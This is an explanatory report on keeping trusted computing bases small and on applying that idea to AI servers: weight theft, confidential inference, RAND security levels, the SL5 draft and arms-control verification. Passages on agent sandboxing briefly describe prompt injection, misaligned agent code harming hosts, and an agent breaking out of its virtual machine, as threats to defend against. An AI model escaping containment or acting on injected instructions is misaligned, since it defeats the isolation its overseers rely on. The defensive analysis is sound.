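# Keeping the trusted computing base small: minimal operating systems and hypervisors for AI deployments

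## What is a trusted computing base?

A trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a given security policy to hold. A security policy is a statement of what must not happen, for example that one customer never reads another customer's files. The policy can fail if a component inside the TCB fails or an attacker takes it over, but it still holds if the same happens to a component outside the TCB. Engineers try to keep the TCB small because somebody has to check everything in it. The idea comes from US military computing in the early 1970s. Engineers now propose it for servers that hold the weights of AI models (the learned numbers that make up a model and let anyone with a copy run it), process private prompts, or run code that an AI agent has written.

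The standard definition of a trusted computing base (TCB) comes from the US Department of Defense (1985), whose evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, define it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system" that together enforce a security policy. Under this definition, enforcement depends only on those mechanisms and on administrators entering the right settings. Even a flawless TCB can leak data if an administrator enters the wrong clearance for a user. The computer scientist Butler Lampson emphasized what lies outside the TCB. In his definition, which Steinberg quotes in *Minimize your TCB using a Microkernel-Based System*, security depends on a small amount of hardware and software, and the much larger remainder "can misbehave without affecting security".

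A component is trusted when security depends on it, and trustworthy when there is good reason to think it works. Steinberg describes large parts of today's operating systems as "trusted, but not trustworthy" because they run with full control of the machine whether or not anyone has examined them closely. Engineers can improve a TCB by removing components, so that security depends on fewer of them, or by examining what remains until there is good reason to rely on it.

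### The layers of a computer

A processor runs code in at least two modes. In privileged mode, code can use every instruction, reach all of memory and control the attached devices. In unprivileged mode, the hardware confines a program to its own memory, and the program must request anything more from privileged code. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in privileged mode, and a program's request to the kernel is called a system call. A driver is the code that operates one kind of device, such as a network card or a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI.

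Linux, the usual choice for AI servers, has a monolithic kernel, which means its drivers, file systems and networking all run inside the kernel with full privilege. A microkernel keeps only the functions that unprivileged programs cannot perform and moves the rest out. Steinberg puts Linux 6.8 at about 25 million lines of code and says drivers make up two thirds of a modern kernel. He puts NOVA, a microkernel he develops, at about 14,000 lines on Intel-type processors. The difference on any one machine is smaller than this, because the Linux count includes drivers for many devices that a given server does not have, and a system built on NOVA still needs drivers, which run as unprivileged programs.

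A hypervisor is privileged software that divides one machine among several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer and runs its own kernel. The system inside a virtual machine is called the guest, and the machine and software that run it are called the host. A program called the virtual machine monitor (VMM), which usually runs outside the privileged core, supplies the virtual disks and network cards that the guest kernel uses. Older papers often use "virtual machine monitor" to mean the hypervisor itself.

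Most kernels and hypervisors are written in C or C++, where a small mistake can make a program read or write memory it should never touch. In a kernel, such a mistake can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of these errors, except in code that the programmer marks as unsafe. Low-level software always needs some unsafe code because it handles hardware directly. Rewriting a driver in Rust makes it more trustworthy, but does not shrink the TCB or fix a driver that correctly implements the wrong rule.

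### Trusted for which policy?

A machine's TCB is defined only relative to a security policy. Suppose a server encrypts model weights, keeps the key, and sends the encrypted file to an outside storage service. If the policy is confidentiality (nobody else reads the weights), the storage service is outside the TCB because it holds only encrypted data. If the policy is integrity (the weights come back unaltered), the service is inside the TCB unless the server checks a cryptographic signature each time it loads the file. If the policy is availability (the weights are there when the server needs them), the service is inside the TCB no matter what the server checks, because it can lose or delete the file.

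Murray, Milos and Hand (2008), in *Improving Xen Security through Disaggregation*, applied this kind of distinction to the open-source hypervisor Xen. They began with an earlier definition, under which a subsystem's TCB is the set of components it depends on, but found it too broad. A program depends on the code that loads it from disk, but if that code cannot read the program's secrets or alter its behaviour, it does not belong in the TCB. For the same reason, they left memory allocation for new virtual machines off their list of privileged operations. A fault there could not expose or corrupt a guest, but it could deny service, so an operator who had promised customers continuous service would have to add it to the list.

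Their analysis also found that the confidentiality TCB was much larger than people had assumed. Researchers had cited Xen's small size as a reason to trust it, but that size covered only the hypervisor. Xen delegates the building of new virtual machines to a privileged virtual machine called Dom0. Dom0 runs a complete operating system, and any program running there with administrator rights could access a guest's memory. Every such program was therefore in every guest's TCB, and the TCB changed whenever the administrator started another one.

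### Where the idea comes from

The US Air Force of the early 1970s wanted to share computers among people with different security clearances, including people with none. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, identified the hard part as the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to attack the machine from within. A locked door and a guarded telephone line do not help against that person. The proposed answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

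- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must invoke it on every access, without exception.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests that are complete.

Anderson then checked a commercial system of the day, GCOS III on a Honeywell computer, against the list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a crude reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read a file or print, and most of the operating system ran in privileged mode with the memory check switched off. This broke the rule that every access must be checked. If the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Several teams had also already broken in, so the system failed the requirement to resist tampering.

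In the study's second volume, Anderson observed that when the whole operating system can reach all of memory, every part of it has to be correct, because an attacker needs only one faulty part. This is why fully privileged code should be small. The same volume equates "small enough" with being capable of proof. Testing could not replace proof. Every known attempt by a hired team to penetrate a system had succeeded, and if one had failed, the owners would have learned only that the system's security was unknown. Anderson also made clear that the reference monitor assumed reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware.

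Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned such experience into general principles. *CSE 127*, a set of university lecture slides (Levchenko, 2017), reprints the page that lists eight of them. The first, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. This is good advice in any engineering, but Saltzer and Schroeder explained why protection needs it more than most. Someone notices when a payroll program adds wrongly, but nobody notices a hole in an access check during normal use, because normal users do not try improper routes. People therefore have to find such errors by reading the software line by line and examining the hardware, which they can only do if the design is small.

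Another of the eight is least privilege, under which every program and user has only the powers the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, since fewer programs could have misused a given power. Least privilege differs from economy of mechanism, which limits how much code holds any power, and a designer can achieve one without the other. Making a kernel very small achieves little if it gives full rights to a large program, as Xen's Dom0 illustrates.

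By 1981 several groups had built security kernels based on Anderson's ideas. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) explained why they had disappointed. Such a kernel imposed one rule on the entire system, and useful programs kept needing exceptions. Rushby's example is the program that queues print jobs. It needs a high clearance to read everyone's files, but the kernel bars highly cleared programs from altering less secret files, since they could leak information that way. The program therefore cannot delete those files after printing them. Designers solved the problem by letting the program override the kernel. Each such exemption added another "trusted process" to the TCB, and nobody had a precise account of what designers had to prove about those processes.

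Rushby proposed starting with separate machines joined by a few known wires and asking what each machine must do. A separation kernel reproduces that arrangement on a single processor. It keeps the parts apart, lets them communicate only through the agreed channels, and leaves particular parts to enforce policy.

Rushby used the example of an encryption device that sits between a computer and a network and must never let user data reach the network unencrypted. One component handles the computer's side, another handles the network's side, and an encryption unit connects them. Packet headers have to bypass the encryption so that the network can deliver the packets. The software on the computer's side is too large to verify, and it could in principle send user data through the bypass. Rushby therefore put a small program, the censor, on the bypass to check that the traffic looks like legitimate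 headers. If each component has its own box and the encryption unit is trusted hardware, the censor is the only software on which the policy depends. If all the components share one processor, the policy also depends on the separation kernel. Rushby noted that the censor reduces the possible leak to an acceptable rate but does not eliminate it.

The Orange Book turned these ideas into a purchasing standard. Its first version appeared on 15 August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Writing Trusted Facility Manuals*, and the Department of Defense adopted it with a few changes in December 1985. It sorts systems into seven classes, from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (verified design). The Department wanted a TCB to be "as simple as possible consistent with the functions it has to perform", and warned that confidence falls as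 the amount of code grows.

The criteria were also meant to cover ordinary commercial products, so "trusted computing base" can mean either a small security kernel or, in a product without one, the entire system. Anderson's "small enough" for analysis became "of sufficiently simple organization and complexity". The criteria did not require manufacturers to put serious engineering into minimising the TCB, or to exclude modules that protection did not need, until class B3, so a product in a lower class could have an official rating and an enormous TCB. Even at B3, evaluators could pass a product in which they had found a few correctable implementation flaws.

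### Size and attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of interfaces through which an attacker can supply input to it. Removing features often shrinks both the TCB and the attack surface, so the two are easy to confuse, but one can also grow while the other shrinks.

Anderson gives an example of a large TCB behind a narrow interface. A computer of the kind that ran GCOS could serve as a secure database if users could only send queries and could not write programs. The attack surface is then the query language, but the TCB still includes the query program, the operating system and the hardware. The main remaining danger was a trap door, a hidden way past the controls that someone had planted during development or maintenance and a user could later trigger. Anderson concluded that everyone who worked on the software would need a clearance. A chat service that accepts only text and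 runs on a full Linux installation is in much the same position.

A TCB can also be small but have a wide interface. Murray and colleagues consider a job in three steps: a privileged operation, an ordinary calculation on its result, and a second privileged operation that uses both. Leaving the calculation outside the TCB keeps the trusted code short. But the trusted code must then check its own earlier output, because untrusted code could have changed it, and handle callers that skip steps or run them in the wrong order. Moving the calculation inside the TCB adds code but removes these problems. Murray and colleagues would accept the longer TCB, since an error in the code that checks untrusted input is likely to let malicious input through.

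Neither quantity has a good unit of measurement. Steinberg counts 461 system calls in Linux 6.8 and 15 in NOVA. These counts convey the difference in scale, but they are rough, because a single Linux call for controlling devices accepts a different set of commands for every driver.

### The TCB of an ordinary AI server

Suppose a company owns a GPU server that runs Linux directly on the hardware and answers prompts over the network. Its policy is that the model weights must not leave the server. The table lists the components that must work correctly for the policy to hold.

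| Component | Why the policy depends on it |
|---|---|
| Processor and its internal firmware | Keeps unprivileged programs out of the kernel's memory and each other's |
| Memory controls for devices (the IOMMU) | Limit which parts of main memory each device can read |
| Management controller | A small separate computer on the mainboard, often with its own network connection, that can restart the server and change what it loads |
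| Boot ROM, early firmware, UEFI firmware and bootloader | Run before Linux and can replace or alter it |
| Linux kernel, with its file systems, networking and drivers | Can read the weights on disk and in memory and send them anywhere |
| GPU driver | Runs partly in the kernel and moves the weights onto the GPU |
| GPU and its firmware | Hold the weights in readable form while the model runs |
| Disks, network cards and their firmware | Store the weights or control the way out, and may be able to read main memory directly |
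| Programs with administrator rights, such as remote login, updates and monitoring | Can open any file and any connection |
| Inference program and its libraries | Load the weights and exchange data with the outside world |
| Compilers and update servers | Produce or deliver most of the software above |

The start-up sequence in the fourth row follows Steinberg, who describes each stage checking the next before handing over control, so that an error in an early stage undermines all the later ones. The last row covers an old concern. Anderson wanted either proof that compilers contained no trap doors or an independent check of their output. By the Orange Book's definition, the policy also depends on the administrators' settings, such as the list of people who may log in. Relatively little remains outside the trusted computing base. One example is a program that runs under an ordinary account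 without permission to read the weights file, since its faults don't threaten the policy as long as the kernel and the processor work correctly.

A server's trusted computing base depends on the policy it must enforce. If the policy covers availability, the trusted computing base also includes the power supply and cooling. If the policy only protects one user's prompts from another user, it excludes the disks, provided that the server never writes prompts to them and the IOMMU blocks them from accessing memory not assigned to them.

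The inference program needs both the weights and the network, so an attacker who takes it over can send the weights out through a permitted connection without breaking Linux. Putting a better kernel underneath, even the seL4 microkernel with its machine-checked proof, would not by itself remove the inference program from the TCB. Rushby's encryption device suggests removing it by forcing everything that leaves the server through a small separate component that checks or limits it, with no other route out. The GPU's driver and firmware are harder to remove, because the GPU must hold the weights to use them.

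On a rented server, the list also includes the provider's hypervisor, VMM, management software and staff. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a blog post by a security engineer, points out that the classical guarantees assumed an owner who controlled the layer beneath each boundary. A kernel can separate programs because it sits below them, but a customer who rents a cloud GPU does not control what sits below the kernel. A small TCB is of little use to that customer without a way to check remotely that the small system is the one running.

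## What would a small trusted base protect in an AI deployment, and who proposes one?

Engineers propose using a small TCB to protect model weights from thieves, to keep users' prompts from whoever operates the machine, and to stop code that an AI agent writes from harming the machine that runs it. Each job has a different adversary and relies on a different set of components.

| Job | What needs protection | Adversary | Where the adversary starts |
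|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding weights | The weights, on disk and in use | Foreign intelligence agencies, criminals, employees | Outside the network, in the supply chain, or at a desk with a valid account |
| Guarding user data | Prompts, files and answers | The machine's operator, or someone who has taken over the operator's accounts | In control of the host, including its hypervisor and kernel |
| Containing agent code | The host, its other users and the network | Code that the agent wrote or downloaded | Inside a virtual machine or a restricted process |

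### Weights, prompts and agent code

Model weights are worth stealing because one file holds the result of all the money spent on training. The US research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that rebuilding a model takes data, chips and algorithms, while a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). Thiergart (2025) warned in *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and model weights, that the thief can also strip out the safety training.

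Some of the possible thieves work for the company. An engineer with administrator rights can copy the file without exploiting a software flaw, so a smaller kernel would not stop them. A small TCB helps against insiders when it removes administrative powers along with code, for example by leaving out remote login.

User data, by contrast, needs protection from whoever controls the server. For a customer who sends medical records to a hosted model, that includes the company that runs the server, its staff, and anyone who has broken into their accounts. These people control the hypervisor and the kernel, so the defence has to work even when the host's software is hostile. One tool for this is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose contents the host's software cannot read. Anthropic's work on confidential inference and Apple's Private Cloud Compute are two attempts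 to prevent the operator from reading prompts.

The customer cannot inspect the server in person, so they rely on attestation, a signed hardware report of what code is running. Attestation identifies the exact code but does not show whether it is secure. Outside experts can read all of the code if the protected area runs only a few thousand lines, but nobody has checked a full Linux installation from end to end.

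Agent code reverses the roles again, because the host needs protection from the code it runs. An AI agent fixing a program will install packages, run tests and start servers, often without a person reading each command first. The code may do harm because the model made a mistake, an attacker hid instructions in a web page the agent read (prompt injection), or the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. This threat resembles the malicious user Anderson described in 1972.

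The TCB for this job is whatever separates the agent's code from everything else. If the agent runs in a container, which is a set of restrictions that a kernel places on a group of programs, the TCB includes that whole kernel. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the TCB doesn't include the guest kernel, because the policy still holds even if the agent takes over that kernel. It does include the hypervisor and usually the VMM. Some designers are trying to shrink or harden this layer, as Amazon has done with the Nitro Isolation Engine for its cloud. The Guillotine proposal of April 2025 describes a hypervisor that could contain a hostile model.

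### RAND's security levels

Few published proposals explicitly call for a small TCB. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which describes a design for checking what AI chips are doing, is one that does. RAND calls for minimal code around the weights, and Thiergart called for radically simpler systems in a talk. The US government's draft on AI data centres and the standard Thiergart later co-wrote both call for strong isolation but don't limit the amount of code that provides it.

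Most of this work uses a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. With the experts' help they estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They then defined five security levels (SLs), each by the attackers it should stop:

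- SL1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: professionals who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, intelligence agencies and the top cyber-capable nations. RAND credits those top nations with the ability to run more than 100 such operations a year.
- SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions in the world.

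A level defined this way does not specify a design. RAND adds a benchmark for each level, listing the measures that would probably be the minimum. It stresses that these lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme.

At SL3, RAND says that any code that accesses the weights should offer only simple forms of access, minimize its attack surface, and use as little external code as possible, all of it well established. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". This is Saltzer and Schroeder's economy of mechanism, applied to only the programs that handle the weights. A company that took the recommendation literally on an ordinary server would have to include the Linux kernel, which can read the weights at any time.

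SL4 adds two hardware measures, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the weight storage and, "when available", confidential computing (running the work inside a TEE). It also calls for a smaller attack surface on other sensitive machines, such as through a restricted interface like a Chromebook's.

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology, on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, puts current best practice at AI companies below SL5 and expects labs to automate AI research before they reach SL5.

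Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, later proposed a government programme to close the gap. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* names the amount of software as an obstacle, since a leading lab's codebase can run to billions of lines. That figure comes from an article about Google's company-wide repository, so it counts everything a very large company maintains, far more than would ever run on a machine that holds weights. Nevo proposes auditing the code, rewriting insecure parts automatically (building on a US defence programme that translates C into Rust), and making formal verification, the machine-checked proof that code meets its specification, usable by engineers who are not specialists in it. These measures would make the existing software more trustworthy without necessarily reducing the amount of it.

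### What the SL5 standard requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the top security level would require in practice. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from the leading labs. The draft is meant to counter an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 expert staff, several years and up to $1 billion. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, so each entry adds guidance or specific values to an existing control.

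The draft comes closest to requiring a small trusted base in its rules about which programs may run. Weights stay inside Weight Enclaves, isolated sections of a network that has no connection to the outside world. An enclave contains "only minimal necessary software", and a program may run there only if it is on an approved list, has passed testing and is cryptographically signed. Staff cannot write and run code interactively inside. These rules keep unneeded programs out, but they do not limit lines of code or require any particular kind of hypervisor or operating system, so they do not exclude a general-purpose Linux kernel.

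A much larger cut in the TCB comes from the hardware. AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) must be able to shut out the computer they are plugged into. The steps go in a fixed order:

1. Data arrives at the accelerator in encrypted form.
2. The accelerator revokes the host's access to the relevant memory.
3. It decrypts the data and does the computation.
4. It encrypts whatever has to leave.
5. Only then does it give the host access again.

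The host cannot override this, even with full privileges. If the mechanism works, the host's kernel and hypervisor can no longer read the weights, so most of the host's software is no longer part of the TCB for confidentiality, and nobody has to rewrite an operating system. But the policy then depends heavily on the accelerator's firmware. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change the firmware can switch off the memory isolation, the attestation and the encryption. The accelerator must therefore reject any firmware that its manufacturer has not signed.

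A hostile host also keeps some influence, because it controls what the accelerator runs. Even if each operation is harmless on its own and properly signed, the host could arrange them in a sequence that copies the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. To prevent it, the firmware could accept only approved sequences, or developers could fuse many small operations into one large one and verify that it does not leak data. The draft lists the feasibility of both approaches as an open question, for training as well as for running models.

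Available chips fall short because, according to the draft, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a TEE in the main processor, which keeps that processor in the TCB, and commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the main processor from the TCB.

The draft's last defence against theft is a hardware limit on how much data can leave an enclave per second. One terabyte of weights is eight trillion bits, so a thief would need about 93 days to copy it out at one megabit per second, and less than a day at 100 megabits per second. The draft does not specify the rate. Like the censor in Rushby's encryption device, the limiter slows a leak without ending it, but it still works if an attacker controls every program inside the enclave. If the policy is only that nobody copies the full weights out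 over the network within a month, the TCB could then be little more than the limiter and the guards and walls that prevent anyone from connecting another cable.

This works only because the weights are much larger than the answers that have to cross the boundary, an assumption that Thiergart and colleagues state explicitly. It does little to protect a lab's research secrets. Thiergart noted in a talk that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adds that a person can pass on some secrets in a brief conversation.

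Virtual machines appear in the draft mainly as a place to run AI-written code. Its main case is a lab close to automating AI research, where models write and run experiments without full human review of the code. The experiments must run outside the Weight Enclaves, in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. An agent that broke out of its virtual machine would at first reach only the wider internal network, not the weights. This is sensible, but the wider network holds research that the draft also counts as critical, and the draft sets no standard for how strong the virtual machine must be. It leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions.

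### Why the operating system can wait, and whether it should

The gap on hypervisors and operating systems exists partly because the task force is starting with measures that need years of preparation, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Version 0.1 covers only those. The task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. A chip's security features have to be designed in before it is manufactured, so a lab that asks for them afterwards has to wait for another generation. The complete standard will build on existing US government baselines, which could add requirements for the rest of the software.

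It is less clear that the software can wait. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart called radical simplification a massive infrastructural effort that had to happen within one or two years, and listed as an open problem what a much simpler set of software for training AI would look like. The 2026 draft does not address that problem. A lab could add a program to an approved list in an afternoon, but replacing the operating system under a training cluster means finding or writing drivers for every device in it, which has its own long lead time. The draft recommends that labs consider custom versions of critical components when they cannot accept the risk from suppliers. A purpose-built hypervisor could be one such component, though the draft does not mention it.

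Other questions remain open in the draft itself:

- whether suitable accelerators will be available in time;
- whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help;
- whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data;
- whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state attacker.

If those links can't, labs would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

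### Isolation in the NIST and ETSI documents

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on the same kind of facility, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239), and took comments until late September. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and look for threats that existing guidance misses. Their discussion of isolation is mostly about how it can fail. Operators use containers and virtual machines to divide machines among customers, and also as sandboxes, isolated workspaces where agents can run code. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code may break out of a container or virtual machine and reach the host, and that flaws in the hypervisor can compromise the workloads running on it. They count autonomous agents among the possible insiders.

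There are also risks below the operating system. A server's management controller can change start-up settings and install firmware, and an attacker who controls the firmware can keep access even after all the software is reinstalled. An accelerator that does not clear its memory between jobs can expose one customer's data to the next.

They recommend a hardware root of trust (a fixed component that checks software before it runs), confidential computing, and zero trust, but never call for a small code base. Zero trust means that no user or program gets access merely for being inside the network, and that the system checks every request. It does not mean an empty TCB, because some component has to do the checking, and security depends on that component being correct, just as it did with Anderson's reference monitor.

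Guo and Tomlinson also describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared data centres. Users want their data private, model owners want their weights safe, and operators want protection from whatever customers run. A single small TCB that all three could inspect would help, but their interests would still conflict. The draft advises operators to log users' queries and the model's answers to detect anyone copying a model by querying it at scale. A system that hides prompts from the operator cannot hand over those logs, so it must either do without them or move the logging and detection software inside the protected area, where it becomes part of every user's TCB.

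In May 2026, the European standards body ETSI issued *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform*, a technical specification for designers of such platforms in data centres and at the network's edge. It covers isolation of accelerator resources and protection of models and data during processing, with annexes on confidential computing and on measured boot, which records what software a machine loads as it starts. It also describes a component called a "minimal system". ETSI pairs this component with recovery, so it seems to be something to restart from after a failure and not the system that runs the workload, although its name suggests a small TCB.

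### Software that rival states could both accept

The clearest case for a small TCB comes from arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways two states could check that each is following agreed rules on large AI systems, without exposing models or data to the other. Security features inside the AI chips could record what the chips ran. Separate devices could tap the network between chips, and others could measure power use. The remaining three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

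Using AI chips to check what ran on them requires a secure hypervisor and operating system, or an equivalent, because untrustworthy host software could falsify the record. Baker and colleagues therefore include among their research problems how to verify an AI workload "given verifiable system software". They found a plausible way to address every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states will be able to cheat the technical methods until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

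The system software on a monitoring device can be much smaller than Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code, and this makes verifying it more realistic. The device does one fixed job on hardware that its designers choose, so it doesn't need the drivers and features of a general-purpose server. Baker and colleagues note that separate devices could be fitted to existing chips and optimized for security. Such a device also doesn't have to be fast enough to train a model, so its designers can trade performance for simplicity, which a lab cannot do on its main cluster.

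*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* divides the work between powerful hardware and separate, "minimalist" TCBs. The powerful hardware, which can be as complicated as necessary, repeats parts of a declared computation to check whether the results match. The TCBs do the security-critical work. The two sides do not need a chip that both of them trust, and confidential data never leaves the monitored building, even in encrypted form. The design can in principle use parts already on sale, but it requires guards and inspectors to make sure that people install and wire the devices correctly. Each side therefore also has to trust the people who control the building.

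## Does less trusted code mean fewer exploitable flaws?

Less trusted code usually means fewer exploitable flaws, but the programming language, the amount of checking and the structure of the system also matter, sometimes more than size. The argument for a small TCB makes three claims:

- The number of flaws grows with the amount of code.
- One flaw in privileged code can be enough to break the whole system.
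- People and tools can check a small amount of code more thoroughly.

Engineers usually estimate the number of flaws from the number of lines. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) uses a rule of thumb of 1 to 3 bugs per 1,000 lines, from a 2004 study of software reuse. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) also cite a 1997 estimate that averaged 6 bugs per 1,000 lines, with 0.5 to 1 in the best code. They doubt that kernels are near the low end, because kernel code is complex.

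In a monolithic kernel, any of those bugs could be serious. *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* (2024) gives the example of a memory error in Linux's driver for Marvell Wi-Fi chips. The driver has nothing to do with files or passwords, but the error could let an attacker run code inside the kernel, which controls both.

A small kernel is also far easier to verify formally. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification.

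### The arithmetic of small and large kernels

At 1 to 3 bugs per 1,000 lines, a kernel of 10,000 lines (roughly the size of seL4) would have 10 to 30 bugs, and one of 25 million lines (roughly the size of Linux) would have 25,000 to 75,000. Most bugs are of no use to an attacker. If 1% of bugs are exploitable, independently of one another, the chance that a kernel with *n* bugs has at least one exploitable bug is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

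The chance of at least one exploitable bug is about 10% for the small kernel if it has 10 bugs, and 26% if it has 30. For the large kernel it is practically 100%, and the expected number of exploitable bugs is 250 to 750. The small kernel is much safer, but real microkernels have had exploitable flaws too. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on microkernels.

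A kernel can lose most of its code and still be likely to contain exploitable flaws. If engineers removed 90% of the large kernel, the remaining 2.5 million lines would still contain 25 to 75 exploitable bugs, and an attacker may need only one. The chance of having none reaches 50% only when the code shrinks to between 23,000 and 69,000 lines. Smaller reductions still help, because they leave fewer bugs for attackers to find and for maintainers to fix.

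The 1% is an illustration, though some old evidence supports it. In 2005, Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray's *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems* reported that the number of known vulnerabilities in five versions of Windows was between 0.08% and 1.79% of the number of known defects. The lowest figure, for Windows XP, is probably too low, because the defect count came from a test version and people had had less time to find vulnerabilities. Across that range, the small kernel's chance of having an exploitable bug runs from under 1% to 42%. The large kernel would have at least 20 such bugs even at the lowest rate.

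Treating bugs as independent is also a simplification. A programmer who misunderstands a rule may break it in several places, so exploitable bugs can cluster. For a given average number of bugs, clustering makes a small kernel more likely to have none, but it also makes a kernel that has one more likely to have several.

### A study of critical Linux flaws

According to Biggs and colleagues, nobody had measured the security benefit of a small TCB until 2018. They examined all 115 Linux flaws rated critical (at least 9 out of 10) in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities by late 2017. For each flaw, they assessed what an attacker could still do on an operating system with the same functions as Linux but built on a microkernel.

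They judged the harm each flaw would do to an imaginary application that does a security-critical job and has no bugs of its own. It needs only a network connection, stored files and a screen. It protects itself where it can, for example by encrypting everything it sends, so an attacker who takes over the networking code can cut the connection but cannot read the traffic. They assumed the worst plausible outcome for each flaw, so if a catalogue entry listed running code as a possibility, they assumed that an attacker could do it.

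Two of the authors scored every flaw separately, and the third decided the cases where they disagreed. Three entries had too little information to score. The other 112 came out as follows:

| Effect of the new design | Flaws | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by the microkernel design | 33 | 29% | A driver for wireless USB devices, which the application doesn't use |
| Eliminated if the microkernel is also formally verified | 12 | 11% | Faulty handling of memory permissions on some Nexus devices |
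| Strongly mitigated: a service may stop working | 19 | 17% | A crash in the networking code |
| Weakly mitigated: data may still leak or change | 43 | 38% | Control of the GPU, and so of the screen |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% | A touchscreen driver that could replace the phone's start-up software |

A verified microkernel would have eliminated 40% of the flaws, and 96% would no longer have been critical. Biggs and colleagues estimated the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. They concluded that the monolithic design is flawed and a root cause of most compromises.

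The 96% figure holds only for a verified kernel. The 12 flaws in the second row are in functions that any kernel must perform, such as managing memory, so an unverified microkernel could have the same flaws with the same consequences. Without verification, the share of flaws that are no longer critical falls to 95 of 112, or 85%.

The study is mainly a test of isolation. An operating system with all of Linux's functions might need about as much code as Linux, whatever its kernel. The benefit comes from running most of that code without privilege, so that each application depends only on the parts it uses. An operator who made Linux smaller without dividing it up could not expect the same results.

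The weakly mitigated flaws matter most for AI servers. Heiser explains in *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security*, a 2018 blog post about the study, that most of these flaws gave an attacker control of the GPU. He was concerned about a fake screen that tricks someone into typing a password. People don't type passwords into an AI server's screen, but its GPU holds the model weights, so a better kernel would not protect the weights from an attacker who controlled the GPU.

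### How far to trust the result

Heiser leads the development of seL4 and has spent decades on microkernels, so he had a stake in the outcome. His blog post calls the use of Linux in security-critical systems "professional malpractice". But the study lists every flaw and its score, so others can check them, and some of its assumptions put microkernels at a disadvantage. For example, it requires the screen to stay trustworthy, although many programs do not need a screen.

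The bigger problem is that the alternative system did not exist. The study could count the recorded Linux flaws that the new design would block, but not any flaws that the design's own drivers, file systems and communication between components would introduce. When a reader of the blog post asked about new kinds of attack, Heiser said he did not see how a better architecture would create any. He accepted that the benefits might be overestimated, because a real system can be harder to keep modular than its designers expect, but he considered the risk low.

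The scores also depend on judgement. In the paper's text, a flaw in a Linux file system counts as a threat only to availability if the application encrypts its files, but the full list of scores marks the same flaw as a threat to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Years later, a reader asked Heiser why two flaws in USB code had received different scores, and he could no longer reconstruct the reason. Correcting one or two cases would barely change the totals, but the nine-point uncertainty does not cover such mistakes.

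The data are also old and uneven. Of the 115 flaws, 74 have catalogue numbers from 2016 or 2017, so the results mostly describe two years of discoveries. Since then, the Linux project has started assigning the numbers for its own kernel, and it gives them to a much wider class of bugs.

### Later evidence

In *Microkernel Goes General*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) describe HongMeng, a microkernel with Linux's functions that Huawei has installed on tens of millions of routers, cars and phones. It runs Linux applications and reuses Linux drivers. They report that file systems, drivers and other modules make up about 80% of Linux's code and account for 90% of roughly 1,000 vulnerabilities over four years. They estimate that about 80% of the vulnerabilities were data leaks that proper isolation would prevent.

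This supports Biggs and colleagues' main finding that most flaws are in code that does not need full privilege. The percentages are not directly comparable because the Huawei figures cover flaws of every severity. They also come from people who build a microkernel.

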